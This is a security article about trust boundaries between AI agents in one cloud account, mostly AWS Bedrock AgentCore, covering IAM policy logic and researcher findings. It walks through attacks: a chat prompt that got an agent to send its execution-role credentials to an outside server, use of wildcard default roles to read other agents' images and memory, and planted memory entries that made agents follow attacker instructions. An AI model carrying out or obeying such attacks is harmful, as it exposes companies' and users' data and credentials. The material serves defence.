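# Trust boundaries between AI agents in a public cloud account: how they fail and how to test them

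## Agents in a shared cloud account and the boundaries between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a short piece of code. Many organisations run their agents in a public cloud, where a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. One cloud account can hold agents with very different jobs, such as a support agent that talks to anyone who visits the company's website and an agent that reads the company's invoices. There should be a trust boundary between them, a line that no person, program or agent should be able to cross without an enforced check.

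The boundary between agents in a cloud account consists mostly of permissions, so understanding it starts with how a cloud provider decides who may do what. The example used here is AWS and its agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

### Accounts, roles and policies

A cloud account holds a customer's resources, such as storage buckets, databases, logs and running programs. AWS calls the account the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud. Every request within the account comes from an identity, which may belong to a person or a program.

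Programs mostly act through roles. In *IAM roles*, AWS defines a role as an identity that has specific permissions but no password or permanent key. (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management, the part of AWS that checks requests.) Whoever assumes a role receives temporary credentials and uses the role's permissions in place of their own. The role's trust policy lists who may assume it, and its permissions policy lists which actions it can take on which resources. A permission can name one bucket, or it can use an asterisk, meaning "all", to cover every bucket, which makes it a wildcard permission. An agent's execution role is the role whose permissions the agent uses when it acts.

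### An example account, and one request through it

Take a company that keeps three identities of this kind in one account.

| Identity | Who writes its input | What its role allows |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Anyone who visits the website | Look up an order; read the help pages; read and write its own memory |
| Finance agent | The finance staff | Read the billing files; read and write its own memory; run code in the interpreter |
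| Code interpreter | The finance agent | Read the billing files |

The code interpreter is a managed environment where an agent runs code, and it has its own execution role. This setup follows an AWS example, *Using Terminal Commands with an execution role*, in which the interpreter's role can read and write files in a single named bucket.

When a customer asks the support agent about a late parcel, the website passes the text to the agent's program, which sends it to the language model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs (here, "look up order" and an order number). The model only produces text, so nothing has touched the company's data yet. The agent's program then carries out the call. It fetches temporary credentials for the execution role from the metadata service, an internal address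 that supplies them, and sends a signed request to the order database. AWS checks the request, and the database returns the order. The program sends the result to the model, which writes an answer to the customer.

According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the request that IAM checks includes the identity that sent it, the action, the resource, and surrounding facts such as the time and the network address. The identity is the execution role. The request does not include the customer's identity or the reasoning that led the model to make the call.

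An agent's list of tools doesn't limit what an attacker can reach either. AWS warns in *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that any code running inside the agent's machine can request the role's credentials from the metadata service. For example, if a support agent's only tool looks up orders but its role also grants access to the payroll database, an attacker who runs code in that machine can access the payroll database.

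### The parts of an agent platform

An organisation could build all this itself, but a managed platform supplies the parts ready-made. One agent might reach any of these parts in another agent.

The runtime hosts the agent's program. AgentCore usually gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine that separates it from other sessions on the same hardware, and destroys the microVM when the session ends. Agent memory holds conversation history and facts that an agent reads in later sessions. According to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, the code interpreter runs Python, JavaScript or TypeScript that the model has written, for fifteen minutes by default and up to eight hours. A credential store keeps the keys and tokens that agents use to sign in to outside services such as Slack. The runtime starts the agent from a container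 image, a package of code and settings stored in a registry with the other agents' images.

AWS distinguishes management events, which record changes to resources, from data events, which record their use. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, a post for the cloud-security company Mitigant, points out that customers have to switch on logging of data events. If one agent reads another agent's memory in an account with default settings, AWS's audit log doesn't record it.

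The microVM keeps one session's processor, memory and files separate from another's, but it doesn't limit what a request may do after leaving the machine. If the support agent's role allows it to read the finance agent's stored memory, the read succeeds even when the microVM's isolation is intact. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* record that since August 2026 AgentCore has also offered a runtime type called Instances, on which several agents can share one machine. Keeping those agents separate depends even more on permissions.

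Agents' roles tend to start out with broad permissions. The sample execution role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* lets an agent fetch images from every repository in the account and write to every agent's log, though it limits some other permissions to resources that carry the agent's name. Two agents with roles copied from this sample can download each other's code. Researchers have built attacks that exploit even broader default roles.

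### How AWS decides a request

AWS refuses every request by default. An explicit allow in a policy overrides that refusal, and an explicit deny in any policy overrides every allow.

Permission can come from two kinds of policy. An identity policy belongs to a role and lists what the role may do. A resource policy belongs to a resource, such as a bucket, and lists who may use it. A company can also set limiting policies for its whole organisation or for a single role. These grant no access, but where they exist, they must also allow the request.

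Write I for "the identity policy allows the request", R for "the resource policy allows it", L for "every limiting policy in force allows it" and D for "some policy explicitly denies it". Then, leaving exceptions aside, AWS allows a request in these cases:

- role and resource in the same account: (I or R) and L and not D
- role and resource in different accounts: (I and R) and L and not D

The "or" in the first line comes from AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. If one of the two policies allows the request and the other neither allows nor denies it, AWS allows the request. For a request across accounts, AWS evaluates the request once in each account, and both evaluations must allow it.

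AWS (2025) lists two exceptions among resource policies. A role's trust policy and an encryption key's policy must always contain an explicit allow, even within one account. A resource policy that names a particular session of a role can also bypass limits set on that role. These exceptions matter when checking a real account, but most of the argument depends only on the two formulas.

In an example from AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, a developer named Carlos has a role in one account, and the role's policy allows every operation on objects in a production bucket in a second account. The bucket's policy allows his role to read and write objects but leaves out deletion, so Carlos can save a file there but can't delete one. If the role and the bucket were in the same account, with both policies unchanged, he could also delete files, because the role's own policy would be enough.

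### Why a separate account is a stronger line than a separate role

Suppose a developer mistakenly gives the support agent's role permission to read every bucket. In the shared account, the agent can then read the billing files, even if the billing bucket's policy doesn't mention it. If the billing bucket were in a second account, the same mistake would not expose the files, because that account's administrator would also have to grant the agent access.

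AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* lists putting unrelated workloads with different data sensitivity in one account as an anti-pattern, and rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high. The example account fits that anti-pattern, but it is understandable that a company would build it. AWS's *Overview* of AgentCore suggests, as one use, an internal platform where a company's developers share approved tools and memory stores, and sharing is simplest when everything is in one account.

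A second account can still fail as a boundary. If a resource policy names a whole outside account instead of one role in it, any role in that account can get in if its own policy allows the access. The outside account's administrators then decide alone who gets access. Moving the billing files to a new account may also not help much unless the company moves the code interpreter too. If the interpreter stays behind with permission to read the files, anything that can run code in it can still get them.

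A company can harden a shared account by attaching an explicit deny to the billing bucket for every role except the two that need access. No allow elsewhere will override that deny. In November 2026 AWS extended organisation-wide resource control policies to AgentCore, so a central team can now set such limits on all agent resources at once. But somebody still has to remember to write the deny, and to write it correctly, whereas access between accounts is refused by default.

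### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A permission check can establish that a role may do something. It cannot establish whose idea the request was.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened almost fifty years ago at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler could also update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not write to. According to the University of Texas lecture slides *Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging text overwrote the billing records. The compiler had one authority from the user and another from the administrator, but neither was tied to a particular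 file.

A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone without that authority misuses. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes two versions and how AWS guards against each. In the first, an outside vendor holds roles in many customers' accounts, and one customer tries to get the vendor to act on another's account. To prevent this, the vendor must present an identifier unique to each customer when it assumes that customer's role. In the second, the deputy is an AWS service, and a condition ties the service's access to a particular account or resource. AgentCore's execution roles use this kind of condition, so that an outsider cannot get AgentCore to assume the company's role for them.

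Neither remedy helps when the agent is the confused deputy. A manipulated support agent sends its requests under the right role and from the right account, so they satisfy every condition in the trust policy.

An agent is much easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, which took one file name from the user, because an agent decides what to do next from free text. Prompt injection is text that causes an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the chat window or plant it in a web page, an attachment, a memory record or another agent's reply, since the model receives all of these as text, together with the developer's instructions. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* lists preventing prompt injection among the customer's responsibilities, but the division of responsibilities between AWS and the customer has its own gaps.

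Filters and better-trained models make each injection attempt less likely to succeed, but that may not be enough for a public agent, because an attacker can easily keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in a thousand works and attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a defender may notice the repeated attempts.

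The safe assumption is therefore that anyone who can write an agent's input may control the agent. A company that treats its own software as hostile will give up useful features, and most agents refuse most malicious requests most of the time. But these refusals affect how often attacks happen more than where the boundary lies. A model that refuses a request today might comply after an update or if the request is reworded, so a trust boundary needs a check that holds whatever the model does.

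### Boundary claims and reach

A boundary claim is a testable statement that a given agent cannot perform a given action on a given resource, even when an attacker controls that agent. It is narrower than "our agents are isolated", which is hard to test because it is unclear what result would prove it wrong. A boundary claim has four parts: the agent, the action, the resource and the condition under which the claim holds. These correspond to the parts of a permission, so a tester can compare the claim with the policies in the account. The condition can be "always" or something more specific. For example, a claim might say that the support agent, in a session opened for one customer, cannot read another customer's records. Since October 2026, AgentCore has had a feature for this case that can restrict each session to its own data, even when sessions share a role.

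Reading an agent's own policy does not show everything the agent can access, because it can act through other identities. Suppose the support agent needs to draw charts, so a developer lets its role run code in any interpreter in the account. The role's policy still does not mention billing files. But Torkura stresses that code in an interpreter runs under the interpreter's role, whoever sent it. In the example account, that role can read the billing files, so the support agent can now read them by sending code to the interpreter. Invoking another agent works similarly, because the second agent acts under its own identity, with its own tools and memory.

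Reach is the term for everything an agent can affect, directly or by acting through other identities. To define it exactly, write direct(p) for the set of action-and-resource pairs that AWS would allow to identity p itself. Draw an arrow from p to q if p can do any of the following:

- assume q's role
- run code in an environment that holds q's credentials
- put text in front of an agent that acts as q, by invoking it or by writing to something it will read

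Then reach(p) is the union of direct(p) and direct(q) for every identity q that can be reached from p by a chain of arrows of any length. This is called a transitive closure. If A can act through B, and B through C, then A's reach includes what C can do, even if no policy mentions A and C together. A boundary claim is safe if, whenever its condition holds, the agent's reach does not include the claim's action on its resource.

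The definition overstates reach for the third kind of arrow. An agent that receives hostile text may ignore it, so some of what counts as within reach will be hard to get in practice. The definition can also understate reach if the person drawing the arrows forgets one. For example, a spreadsheet that one agent fills in and another reads each morning is an arrow, but no list of roles will show it as one.

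As a rule of thumb, AWS advises that a resource's execution role should have no more privileges than the identities that can invoke it. If that held along every arrow, no step in a chain would add privileges that the first identity lacked, so reach(p) would equal direct(p) and the calculation would be unnecessary. The finance agent and its interpreter follow the rule because the finance agent can already read the billing files, but the support agent's new charting permission breaks it.

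The rule needs to be stricter for a public agent. The company's web server invokes the support agent and may have many privileges, while the people who write the text have none. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule and still let strangers direct it to do much more than they could do themselves. A better rule for such agents is to let the role do only what the company would let a stranger do. Even this is difficult to follow exactly, because the support agent must be able to look up everybody's orders to show each customer their own.

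For the example account, with the permissions in the table, the company would want to make at least three claims:

1. The support agent cannot read any billing file, under any condition.
2. The support agent cannot read or write the finance agent's memory, under any condition.
3. The support agent cannot invoke the finance agent, under any condition.

If the third claim is false, so is the first, because an attacker who controls the support agent can write the finance agent's input, and the finance agent can read the billing files. The first is also false if the writing half of the second is false, because text in the finance agent's memory is input to its later sessions. A complete demonstration of the first claim would therefore also establish the third and the writing half of the second. Checking the claims one at a time is still worthwhile, because the company can tell which permission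 to remove if the third fails, but may not be able to if the first fails.

The third claim is also the one a business is most likely to want to relax. Someone will eventually propose that the support agent pass refund cases to the finance agent. The claim then needs a condition, perhaps that the support agent may send only a case number. If it may send free text, a stranger can again write the finance agent's input, and none of the three claims holds.

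## What cloud providers promise to isolate and what they leave to customers

The provider's documentation is the first evidence for or against a claim about a trust boundary. Anyone can read it, and it covers parts of the platform that no customer can inspect. It also establishes who was responsible for a given check, which matters after an incident.

### AWS's half and the customer's half

AWS is responsible for the machines. It promises that code in one session's microVM cannot escape or touch another customer's workloads, and it patches the underlying operating system. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, role and network settings, and for deciding who may call the agent. AWS warns customers not to use automatically generated roles in production.

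The customer is also responsible for matching sessions to users. Suppose the company's web server invokes the support agent for every visitor under a single role. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, AgentCore checks that the role may invoke the agent and that the session identifier has the right format, but it does not check that the session belongs to the visitor. If the web server accepts the identifier from the visitor's browser, one visitor can enter another's session by supplying that person's identifier, even though the microVM's isolation still works. The server should therefore derive the identifier from the visitor's sign-in. For high-security systems, AWS recommends a separate calling role for each user or group of users.

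Some permissions to use an agent are stronger than others. One lets the caller state which user the agent is acting for, and AWS does not verify the name. Another lets the caller run shell commands inside the agent's session, with access to its files and credentials. If the support agent's role had this second permission on all agents, the support agent could run commands with the finance agent's credentials and do anything the finance agent can do. A policy that allows every AgentCore action includes both permissions.

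When logging is on, AWS's audit log records the caller and the session identifier together, so the company can search for a role that entered a session that another role opened. This search finds nothing when one web server makes the calls for everyone, because the log records the same role each time.

### Isolated from whom

AWS says its microVMs help create "complete separation between user sessions". In statements like this, isolation means separating machines, usually to protect one customer or user from another. The promise doesn't cover what an agent's role lets it do to the same customer's other agents.

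On the newer Instances runtime, AWS explains that two agents run on the same instance if they draw on the same pool of machines and a caller invokes them with the same session identifier. AWS states that agents on one instance "are not isolated from each other", even in separate containers, and that they must all trust one another. A claim about an agent's boundary should therefore treat whatever the other agents' roles allow as within its reach.

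Cost gives customers a reason to put several agents on one host. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) cites an analysis by the firm eCorpIT that describes this as a main way to control instance costs. MicroVMs remain the default for short tasks and can be cheaper for agents that sit idle much of the time, so a public support agent has little reason to share an instance.

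Some documentation does promise isolation between agents. In the *Security Overview* for its Azure SRE Agent, which does operations work, Microsoft promises each agent its own sandbox, database and file storage. A company that sees "isolated" on a provider's page should look for a statement this specific.

### Policies attached to an agent

According to AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers can attach a resource policy to an agent's runtime, an endpoint (an address for a particular version of the agent), a memory store and a gateway, which gives agents access to shared tools. The list does not include code interpreters, so the company has to rely on the support agent's own role or an organisation-wide policy to keep that agent out of the finance agent's interpreter.

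When one agent invokes another, AWS evaluates the policies on both the runtime and the endpoint. A caller from a different account needs an explicit allow in both of those policies and in a policy in its own account.

AWS describes the access rules within a single account inconsistently, which affects the claim that the support agent cannot invoke the finance agent. Suppose the finance agent's resource policies list only the finance staff's application, but the support agent's role has a wildcard permission to invoke agents. Under AWS's general table of outcomes, the support agent gets in because its role grants access and the resource policies neither allow nor deny the request. Under the rules specific to runtimes, it is refused because any existing resource policy must allow the request. An explicit deny for every caller except the finance application blocks the support agent under either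 set of rules, and AWS recommends explicit denies for critical controls.

The resource policy is weaker if callers sign in with OAuth tokens from an outside sign-in service instead of AWS credentials. AWS validates the token before it evaluates the policy, so it requires the policy to name everyone as a permitted caller. The policy can still restrict which network a request comes from, but the token settings determine which callers are allowed.

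### Trust zones

Policies on individual agents need an overall plan of which agents may call which. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends sorting agents into public, internal operational and privileged trust zones, documenting the permitted paths between zones, and blocking the rest. The support agent would be public and the finance agent privileged. An internal agent that handles refund cases could act as a coordinator, the only agent allowed to call the finance agent.

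AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in several places. Separate networks or firewall groups limit which agents can connect, and resource policies list the coordinators that may invoke each agent. A policy engine at the gateway can check the caller's identity and trust level before allowing a tool call. AWS lists trusting every internal agent as an anti-pattern, along with relying on network separation alone, which lets any agent that reaches another's endpoint give it instructions.

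A gateway only protects an agent if all traffic passes through it. AWS warns that a caller who can reach the runtime directly bypasses the gateway's rules, so the runtime must refuse requests that don't come through the gateway. A gateway shared by two tiers can also connect them. In *Inside the Agent Stack*, a demonstration by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, an insider adds a malicious tool server to a gateway used by the finance team. The public website's agent uses the same gateway, so it picks up the malicious tool without any change to its own code.

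Trust zones establish who is calling, but an authorised coordinator can still be a confused deputy if it forwards a customer's free text. The list of permitted paths should therefore also specify what each path may carry.

### Choosing between roles, networks and accounts

Giving each agent its own role requires no extra machines, but the customer has to write narrow policies and keep them narrow. AWS notes that an execution role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, though the agent's program can request temporary credentials with fewer permissions for a particular task. These temporary credentials limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who runs code in the agent's machine can still get the full role's credentials from the metadata service.

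Separate networks stop an agent from connecting to a database or another agent's endpoint. This is especially useful for databases that accept a password without an IAM check. But AWS states that the metadata service supplies credentials in every network mode, so an agent with an overly broad role can still misuse any AWS service that its network lets it reach. Agents in different tiers also need different firewall groups. In Classmethod's *I confirmed the behavior of ENIs when running Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, an engineer at the consultancy gave ten agents the same subnets and firewall group. Agents set up this way share network interfaces, so a rule based on network addresses can't reliably distinguish between them.

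The customer also has to maintain the network's private endpoints, routes and gateways for outbound traffic, and make sure there are enough IP addresses. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking*, one instance of Foundry, Microsoft's agent platform, supports about 250 projects at low traffic but perhaps only 25 under heavy traffic, because busy projects use more addresses. When the addresses run out, new projects fail to start, and the management portal doesn't show how many are left.

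A separate account gives stronger protection against a mistaken permission but takes more work to set up. AWS requires customers who use its deployment tool to prepare each account and region, and recommends custom deployment roles for production. Calls between accounts also used to need extra roles. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes a software company whose two clients call one support agent from their own accounts. Resource policies let each client call the agent directly, whereas without them the clients would typically have to assume roles that the company would have to maintain in its own account. The company can also use these policies to accept one client's requests only from that client's private network.

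In that design both clients still share an agent. The account boundary blocks unauthorised roles, but the agent and its data stores must keep each client from accessing the other's records.

The example company can probably use these separators best by giving each tier that holds sensitive data its own account, giving each agent in that account its own role, and adding network rules for whatever IAM doesn't protect. The finance agent's memory and interpreter should move with it to the new account.

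### Agent identity at Microsoft and Google

On AWS, the customer chooses an execution role when creating an agent. Microsoft and Google have introduced identities specifically for agents, but an agent doesn't always get its own.

Microsoft Foundry groups agents into projects, and all unpublished agents in a project share one identity. Microsoft tells customers to treat this identity as having a "broader blast radius", meaning that compromising one agent can do more damage. If a developer gives the shared identity access to the billing files so that an unpublished finance agent can read them, an unpublished support agent in the same project can read them too. Publishing an agent gives it its own identity. The shared identity's permissions don't carry over, so an administrator has to grant the new identity the permissions it needs.

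The rule differs for hosted agents, which run the customer's own code in a container. Microsoft gives each one its own identity at deployment, and Microsoft (2026) announced that each session would have a sandbox separated by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Prompt agents, which customers define through configuration alone, are also separated by project at the network level, and all those in a project share one proxy for outgoing traffic. Agents with different levels of trust therefore belong in different Foundry projects.

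Google also gives agents a shared identity by default. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents run under a service account that Google manages unless the customer specifies another, and service accounts are shared across deployed agents. Customers can instead request an individual identity when creating an agent, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Google Cloud ties that identity's access tokens to a certificate, so a thief cannot use a stolen token outside the agent's own environment. The certificate doesn't stop a manipulated agent from misusing its own permissions.

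An agent with its own identity can still receive broad permissions. To simplify deployment, Google Cloud suggests granting common roles to every agent in a project and granting sensitive access to agents individually. One of the common roles in its example covers sessions and memory. A role granted on a whole project normally applies to all resources of the relevant type in that project, so a company should test whether this role lets agents read each other's memory.

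| Boundary | Who enforces it | Default state |
|---|---|---|
| Between customers on AgentCore | AWS | On |
| Between microVM sessions | AWS | On |
| Between users who call through one role | The customer's web server | Off |
| Between agents sharing an AgentCore instance | Nobody | None |
| Between agents' permissions in one AWS account | AWS, following the customer's policies | Access refused until a policy allows it; sample roles allow some shared access |
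| Between AWS accounts | AWS, following policies on both sides | Access refused |
| Between agents' private networks on AWS | AWS, following the customer's network settings | Off until the customer sets it up |
| Between Foundry prompt agents' identities | Microsoft | Shared within a project until publication |
| Between Foundry hosted agents' identities | Microsoft | Separate from deployment |
| Between agents' identities on Google's Agent Runtime | Google, following the customer's choice | Shared service account |

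### What documentation can establish

Documentation is good evidence of how a provider intends its platform to work and which responsibilities it accepts. It is most reliable when the provider admits a gap. AWS has little reason to state that agents on one instance are unprotected from each other unless it is true, so a company can act on that statement without testing it. A promise of isolation is weaker evidence, because the platform may have a flaw or the documentation may be wrong.

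Documentation pages also go out of date and contradict each other. On its page about hosted agents, Microsoft states that they support private networking, but in its overview of the same service it states that they don't during the preview. AWS has reworded its description of networking in the code interpreter's sandbox. Sample policies can contain mistakes too. In AWS's example of the two clients, one policy names an account that appears nowhere else. AWS requires the exact identifier of the resource, so anyone who copied that policy unchanged should get an error, but a mistake that granted too much access would be harder to notice.

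A deployed agent may also behave differently from what its owner expects after reading the documentation. On Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported that an agent's identity kept changing. A moderator explained that Foundry uses either the project's shared identity or the agent's own, depending on how the request runs (SRILAKSHMI C, 2026). A customer who had reviewed only the agent's own permissions would have missed what the agent could do under the shared identity.

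A provider's documentation cannot show which policies a particular customer has attached, or whether someone has changed them recently. For trust zones, AWS recommends automatic checks that raise an alarm when a change opens an unauthorised path. Its ready-made rules detect general problems, such as ports open to the internet, but customers have to write the rules that specify which agents belong in which zone.

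## Controlled attacks through an agent's permissions

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore, a command-line program, can deploy an agent and create its execution role in one step, so a company does not have to write the agent's policies itself. Security researchers have set up agents in their own accounts, some with default roles like this, and attacked them to find out how far someone who controls one agent can get.

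### The starter toolkit's role

When a customer accepts the toolkit's automatic settings, it creates a runtime, a memory store, an image repository and an execution role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined these resources and found that the role had wildcard permissions over container images, agent memory, code interpreters and agent runtimes. Unit 42 named the problem Agent God Mode because an attacker who took over one agent with this role could then compromise every other AgentCore agent in the account.

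The image permission let the agent download any image from any repository in the account, including images of software unrelated to agents. An attacker could read how the other agents worked and collect any passwords their developers had left in the images. Unit 42 carried out this part of the attack, using one agent's role to get a sign-in token for the registry, download another agent's image and browse its files. A company that replaced the toolkit's role with AWS's sample role would still have this gap.

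The memory permission allowed reading from and writing to every agent's memory store, so an attacker could copy what users had told another agent or add text for that agent to read in a later session.

The runtime permission let the agent start any other agent and send it a request. In the example account, the support agent could ask the finance agent for last month's invoices, and the finance agent would look them up with its own permissions. The interpreter permission let the agent run code in any interpreter, including those with more powerful roles than its own.

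For memory, runtimes and interpreters, Unit 42 shows the policy statements and infers from them what an attacker could do. This is good evidence, because AWS allows what a policy allows unless another policy blocks it, but it is weaker than a completed attack. The finance agent might refuse the request, and an interpreter might have no role that is useful to an attacker.

### Why a secret identifier did not protect the memory

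To read a memory store, a caller needs its identifier, and the one in Unit 42's example ends in ten characters that look random. If AWS picks each from the 62 letters and digits, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible endings. An attacker who tried a thousand a second would need about 27 million years to try them all. Unit 42 therefore describes the identifier as the main barrier between one agent and another's memory.

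But an agent needs its identifier to find its memory, so the identifier must be stored where the agent can read it. Unit 42 found it in a settings file inside the downloaded image. An attacker could therefore download the target's image, read the identifier, and use it to copy or alter the target's conversation history.

A reviewer who judged these permissions one at a time could easily miss the danger of having both. The image permission looks like a risk to source code, and the memory permission looks tolerable because nobody can guess the identifiers.

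Keeping identifiers out of images would not have fixed the problem either. Researchers at Zenity Labs later found memory identifiers in the names of an account's logs, which the default role also let them list. Identifiers end up in logs, settings and support tickets because people and programs need them there. The memory is only safe if AWS refuses the request from a caller who already knows the identifier.

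### Borrowing an interpreter's role

Sonrai Security, a cloud-security company, had studied the interpreter permission by itself before Unit 42 published its findings on the toolkit. In Sonrai's *AWS AgentCore*, a researcher called interpreters directly from an ordinary program, with no agent involved. The ready-made interpreter that AWS provides ran the submitted code but held no credentials. Code sent to a custom interpreter with its own execution role ran with that role's permissions, so anyone with permission to invoke such an interpreter can do whatever its role allows.

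An administrator reading an account's policies can easily miss that an agent has access to a role through a code interpreter. A role's trust policy normally shows who can use the role, but an interpreter's role trusts the AgentCore service, which supplies credentials to whatever code is running. If the support agent could invoke the finance agent's interpreter, it could use that interpreter's role without being named in the role's trust policy. To find out who can use the role, an administrator has to search every policy in the account for permission to invoke the interpreter.

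Sonrai Security complained that AWS offered no resource policy to put that list in one place. AWS has since introduced such policies for other parts of AgentCore, but not for interpreters.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* confirms the finding and adds a second route. An attacker who is allowed to create interpreters and pass roles to them can create one with any role that trusts AgentCore. This takes more permissions than invoking an existing interpreter, but it works in an account that has no interpreters. BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing privileged access, blames most accidental escalation paths on role-passing permissions that are broader than the deployment needs.

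AWS's audit log records the creation of an interpreter by default, so it shows when someone has used the second route. Invoking an interpreter is a data event, which the log omits unless the customer has turned on that logging. Even with it on, the log records who called which interpreter and when, but not the code they submitted. Anything the code does to other resources appears under the interpreter's role. An investigator would have to match those actions to a caller by comparing times, which is hard if the finance agent uses the same interpreter all day.

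The simplest remedy is to create the interpreter without a role, which AWS allows. In the earlier example, a developer let the support agent use any interpreter in the account so it could draw charts. Drawing charts does not require access to billing files, so the developer could have given the agent its own interpreter with no role.

Where code does need company data, Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* recommends putting predictable operations into a fixed function behind a gateway. The finance agent could then get a month's invoice total by supplying the month, but couldn't submit its own code. If an interpreter with a role is unavoidable, an organisation-wide policy can deny its use to everyone except one named agent role. The developer who creates the interpreter usually can't set that policy and has to ask the central team to do it.

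### AgentCorruption: starting from a chat message

Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already controlled an agent, whereas Zenity Labs started from outside, as a member of the public would. Its researchers named their attack AgentCorruption and presented it on 8 October 2026 at the SecTor security conference in Toronto.

In *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers built a simple agent with Strands, a kit for writing agents, and gave it the kit's standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch information from the metadata service and send it to a server they controlled. The agent did so, and the information included temporary credentials for the agent's execution role. The same request also worked when the agent had a shell tool.

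The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports that the researchers made the rest of their requests to AWS directly, without the agent. Any instructions or filters that the agent's developer had added no longer applied. The damage the researchers could do depended entirely on the role, and the default role had permissions over the AgentCore resources of the whole region.

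| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| `logs:DescribeLogGroups` | Listed the agents and memory identifiers in the region |
| Read access to every image repository | Downloaded the agents' images, including source code |
| `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime` | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| `ListActors`, `ListSessions`, `ListEvents` | Read users' private conversations with other agents |
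| `CreateEvent`, `DeleteEvent` | Altered conversation histories and long-term memory |
| `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue`, `GetResourceApiKey` | Retrieved keys and tokens for connected services |

If the support agent in the example account had this role, all three boundary claims would be false. An attacker could invoke the finance agent, read and write its memory, and reach the billing files through it. The damage could also extend beyond AWS, as the last row of the table shows, because anyone with an agent's Slack key can use Slack as that agent.

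In the headlines, "all" agents means the AgentCore agents in one account and one region, and the attack did not reach other customers. "Control" means the researchers could call those agents, change their memory and take their keys. Nothing in the table would let an attacker replace an agent's program, because the image permission allowed only reading.

Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) advises giving each agent its own role, limited to the resources it needs. The limit is essential because each copy of the default role covered every agent's resources, so giving agents separate copies would have protected them no better than having them share one.

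### Instructions planted in memory

The researchers also used the memory-write permission to keep influencing agents after the first break-in. According to Cornelißen, they added entries to other agents' long-term memory that told each agent, before every answer, to visit a web address the researchers controlled and follow the instructions there.

When a user next opened a session, the agent loaded the planted entry along with its genuine memories. The model could not reliably distinguish them because both came as text from its own memory store. The agent fetched the page and followed the instructions on it, while the user kept talking to what looked like the company's usual agent. Spcnet.it reports that the planted instructions caused the agent to forward later conversations to the attacker.

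This technique, known as memory poisoning, keeps working after the stolen credentials have expired, which happens within hours, because a memory entry stays until somebody deletes it. The attacker can also change the agent's instructions by editing the web page, without making another request to the AWS account. A company that discovers the theft, replaces the credentials and narrows the role would still have a compromised agent, so the cleanup has to include the agents' memory. Searching that memory by hand is slow, and it helps to have a copy from before the break-in.

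Limiting which web addresses an agent can visit would stop it from collecting new instructions. It would not help against an entry that already contains the whole instruction, such as one telling the finance agent to approve every refund from a particular customer.

Narrower roles prevent one agent from writing to another's memory, but an agent can still poison its own. If a tool returns hostile text and the agent saves it as a fact for later sessions, the agent has used only a permission it needs. The company therefore also needs some control over what its agents save to memory, particularly when the text comes from untrusted sources.

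### How long the default role stayed broad

The dates below, from the researchers' own timelines, show that the 278-day AWS response time often cited in reports of AgentCorruption combines two problems.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the starter toolkit's roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can be made to hand over their credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
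| 28 January 2026 | AWS gives Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| 14 February 2026 | AWS starts all newly deployed agents with a stricter version of the metadata service |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity it is working on the underlying cause; the role is unchanged |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
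| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds a much narrower role |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes |

The 278 days run from Zenity's first report, which was about credentials, to the day it noticed that the role had been narrowed. AWS responded to the credential problem after 51 days by making the metadata service harder to query with a simple web request. Zenity reported the role on 12 January. The role was still broad 161 days later, but AWS had narrowed it by day 260. Cornelißen notes that Zenity doesn't know when the change happened.

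That is still a long time, and arguably it should be counted from an earlier date, because Unit 42 had told AWS about similar permissions in the toolkit's roles eight weeks before Zenity's second report.

The new default role can no longer invoke other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's Secrets Manager. But changing a default normally affects only roles created afterwards, so a company that deployed agents before the end of September 2026 should assume that their roles still have the old permissions until it checks.

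### A wildcard statement and a scoped one

The difference between a broad role and a narrow one can be a few characters. This policy statement lets the support agent use its memory, but the asterisk at the end extends the permission to every memory store in the account and region:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent",
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
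    "bedrock-agentcore:RetrieveMemoryRecords"
  ],
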